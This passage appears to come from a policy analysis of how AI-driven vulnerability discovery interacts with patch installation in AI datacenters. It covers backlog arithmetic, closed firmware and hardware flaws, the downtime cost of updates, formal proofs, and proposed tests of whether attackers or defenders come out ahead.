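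A simple model shows what happens when finding outpaces installing. Suppose a datacenter's software contains 600 flaws and new code adds 5 a month. If AI finds f flaws a month and the operator installs g fixes a month, the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws after t months is

B(t) = (f − g) × t

This holds until AI has found all the old flaws. After that it finds only the 5 new ones each month, and the backlog shrinks. Total exposure can be measured in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month.

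| Found per month | Installed per month | Largest backlog | Backlog cleared after | Exposure from known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 30 | 300 | 24 months | 3,600 flaw-months |
| 55 | 50 | 60 | 13 months | 400 flaw-months |
| 110 | 30 | 457 | 24 months | About 5,500 flaw-months |

Installing fixes two-thirds faster cuts the exposure to a ninth of what it was. Finding flaws twice as fast doesn't finish the cleanup any sooner, because the operator still installs only 30 fixes a month. It only means that more of the unfixed flaws are known.

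Whether that move is dangerous depends on what attackers can find for themselves. If they have equally good AI, they can find the flaws whether or not the defender has, so knowing about many unfixed flaws leaves the defender no worse off. It may even help, since the defender can fix the worst flaws first or block access to them. If attackers have weaker AI, a leaked list or a published patch gives them flaws they would otherwise have missed. In both cases the operator benefits more from installing patches faster than from finding flaws faster.

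The numbers in the table are illustrative, and an attacker would be unable to reach many of the flaws in a real backlog. Removing software also shrinks the backlog.

### Why the balance differs by layer

Anyone can scan open-source code such as Linux or PyTorch, so attackers and defenders start with the same information. Defenders currently have some advantage in tools. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let business customers scan code with its stronger Mythos 5 model but shows them only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This advantage may not last long, because Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

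The maker of closed firmware has the source code and can fix the flaws it finds without waiting for volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, the tool's users patched over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. NVIDIA could presumably find and fix flaws in much of its firmware in the same way.

A buyer of that firmware is in a much weaker position. Moore's team showed that outsiders can turn management-controller firmware back into readable code and search it with AI, but this is slower than reading the source. A buyer who finds a flaw usually can't repair it, while an attacker with the same file doesn't need to. AI therefore helps defenders of closed firmware only if the maker uses it and ships the fixes promptly, which large buyers could require in their contracts.

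AI that gets better at finding hardware flaws helps attackers more with chips already in use and designers more with the next generation, because nobody can patch the circuits of a finished chip. A designer can fix a flaw found before manufacturing, but one that an attacker finds afterwards may remain useful for as long as the chip is in service, unless a change to microcode or firmware can work around it. No such workaround is possible for the memory encryption in Intel's current processors.

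Even when a fix exists, installing it may mean stopping a training run. If updates stopped a whole site for two hours once a week, the site would lose about 1.2 percent of its computing time. Stopping for a full day once a month would lose 3.3 percent. These times are assumed, but losses of this size seem tolerable to protect a valuable model. A bigger worry is that an updated driver or library might slow the run down or change its results, so operators have reason to test each update first.

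Operators can avoid some of the stops for updates. Training software already resumes from checkpoints after hardware faults, so technicians can update a server while it is out for repair. Spare servers would let them update the rest in groups. Carlini and colleagues also want software makers to provide fixes that need no restart, though this is unlikely to be possible for every kind of firmware.

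### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

An attacker's AI can't find the kinds of flaws that a mathematical proof has ruled out. AI seems well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker accepts or rejects each one mechanically. The model's mistakes waste time but don't make the result less safe, provided the checker is sound. People still have to decide what the software should do and write it down precisely. If they leave out a requirement, the proof won't cover it.

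The seL4 proof took about 11 person-years, not counting the reusable tools. At that rate, proving the 8 million lines estimated earlier would take about 10,000 person-years. If AI cut the work tenfold, it would still take about 1,000 person-years, too much for code that changes every week. But a component the size of seL4, such as a small key service, would take only about one person-year. Reducing the work of proof would therefore help most where engineers have already made the trusted base small.

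It is uncertain how much AI has reduced the work of proving systems software correct. The AI Cyber Challenge and Anthropic's flaw counts don't measure this, because finding many flaws doesn't prove that none are left. A useful test would record all the human time a team spends on a new component, including the time to write the specification and to repair the proof after each update.

### What would settle the dispute

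The defenders' case depends on whether they can find most of the flaws before attackers do. Researchers could estimate this by having two independent teams search the same firmware. If one finds a flaws, the other finds b, and m are on both lists, the total number is roughly

N = a × b / m

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80. If 40 of these are the same, the estimated total is 200, and the teams have already found 140 of them. If only 4 are the same, the estimated total is 2,000, which leaves about 1,800 for an attacker to find. The method underestimates the total if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, so the teams should use different models and methods.

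There are isolated examples of such overlap. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's ledger also lists roughly 1,650 duplicates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. They are therefore not evidence that outsiders are finding the same flaws, although VulnCheck treats them as a sign of this.

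Datacenter operators could also publish how long they take to install fixes, from the day the maker releases each one until the last affected server has it. Patch counts don't measure this. A site that usually finished within days would have a good answer to Dai Zovi's argument, at least for reported flaws.

AISI plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A version for AI datacenters could include real racks and firmware, and give attackers and defenders the same AI model. The defenders would have several months to find and fix flaws before the attacks began. Testers could then repeat the attacks on a second copy of the site with a smaller trusted computing base, and compare how often they succeeded on each.

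The same test should continue with newer models, since they may find flaws that earlier models missed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. If each new model finds hundreds more flaws in code that defenders have already scanned, defenders will have to repeat the cleanup each time, and attackers will have a chance to find the flaws first.
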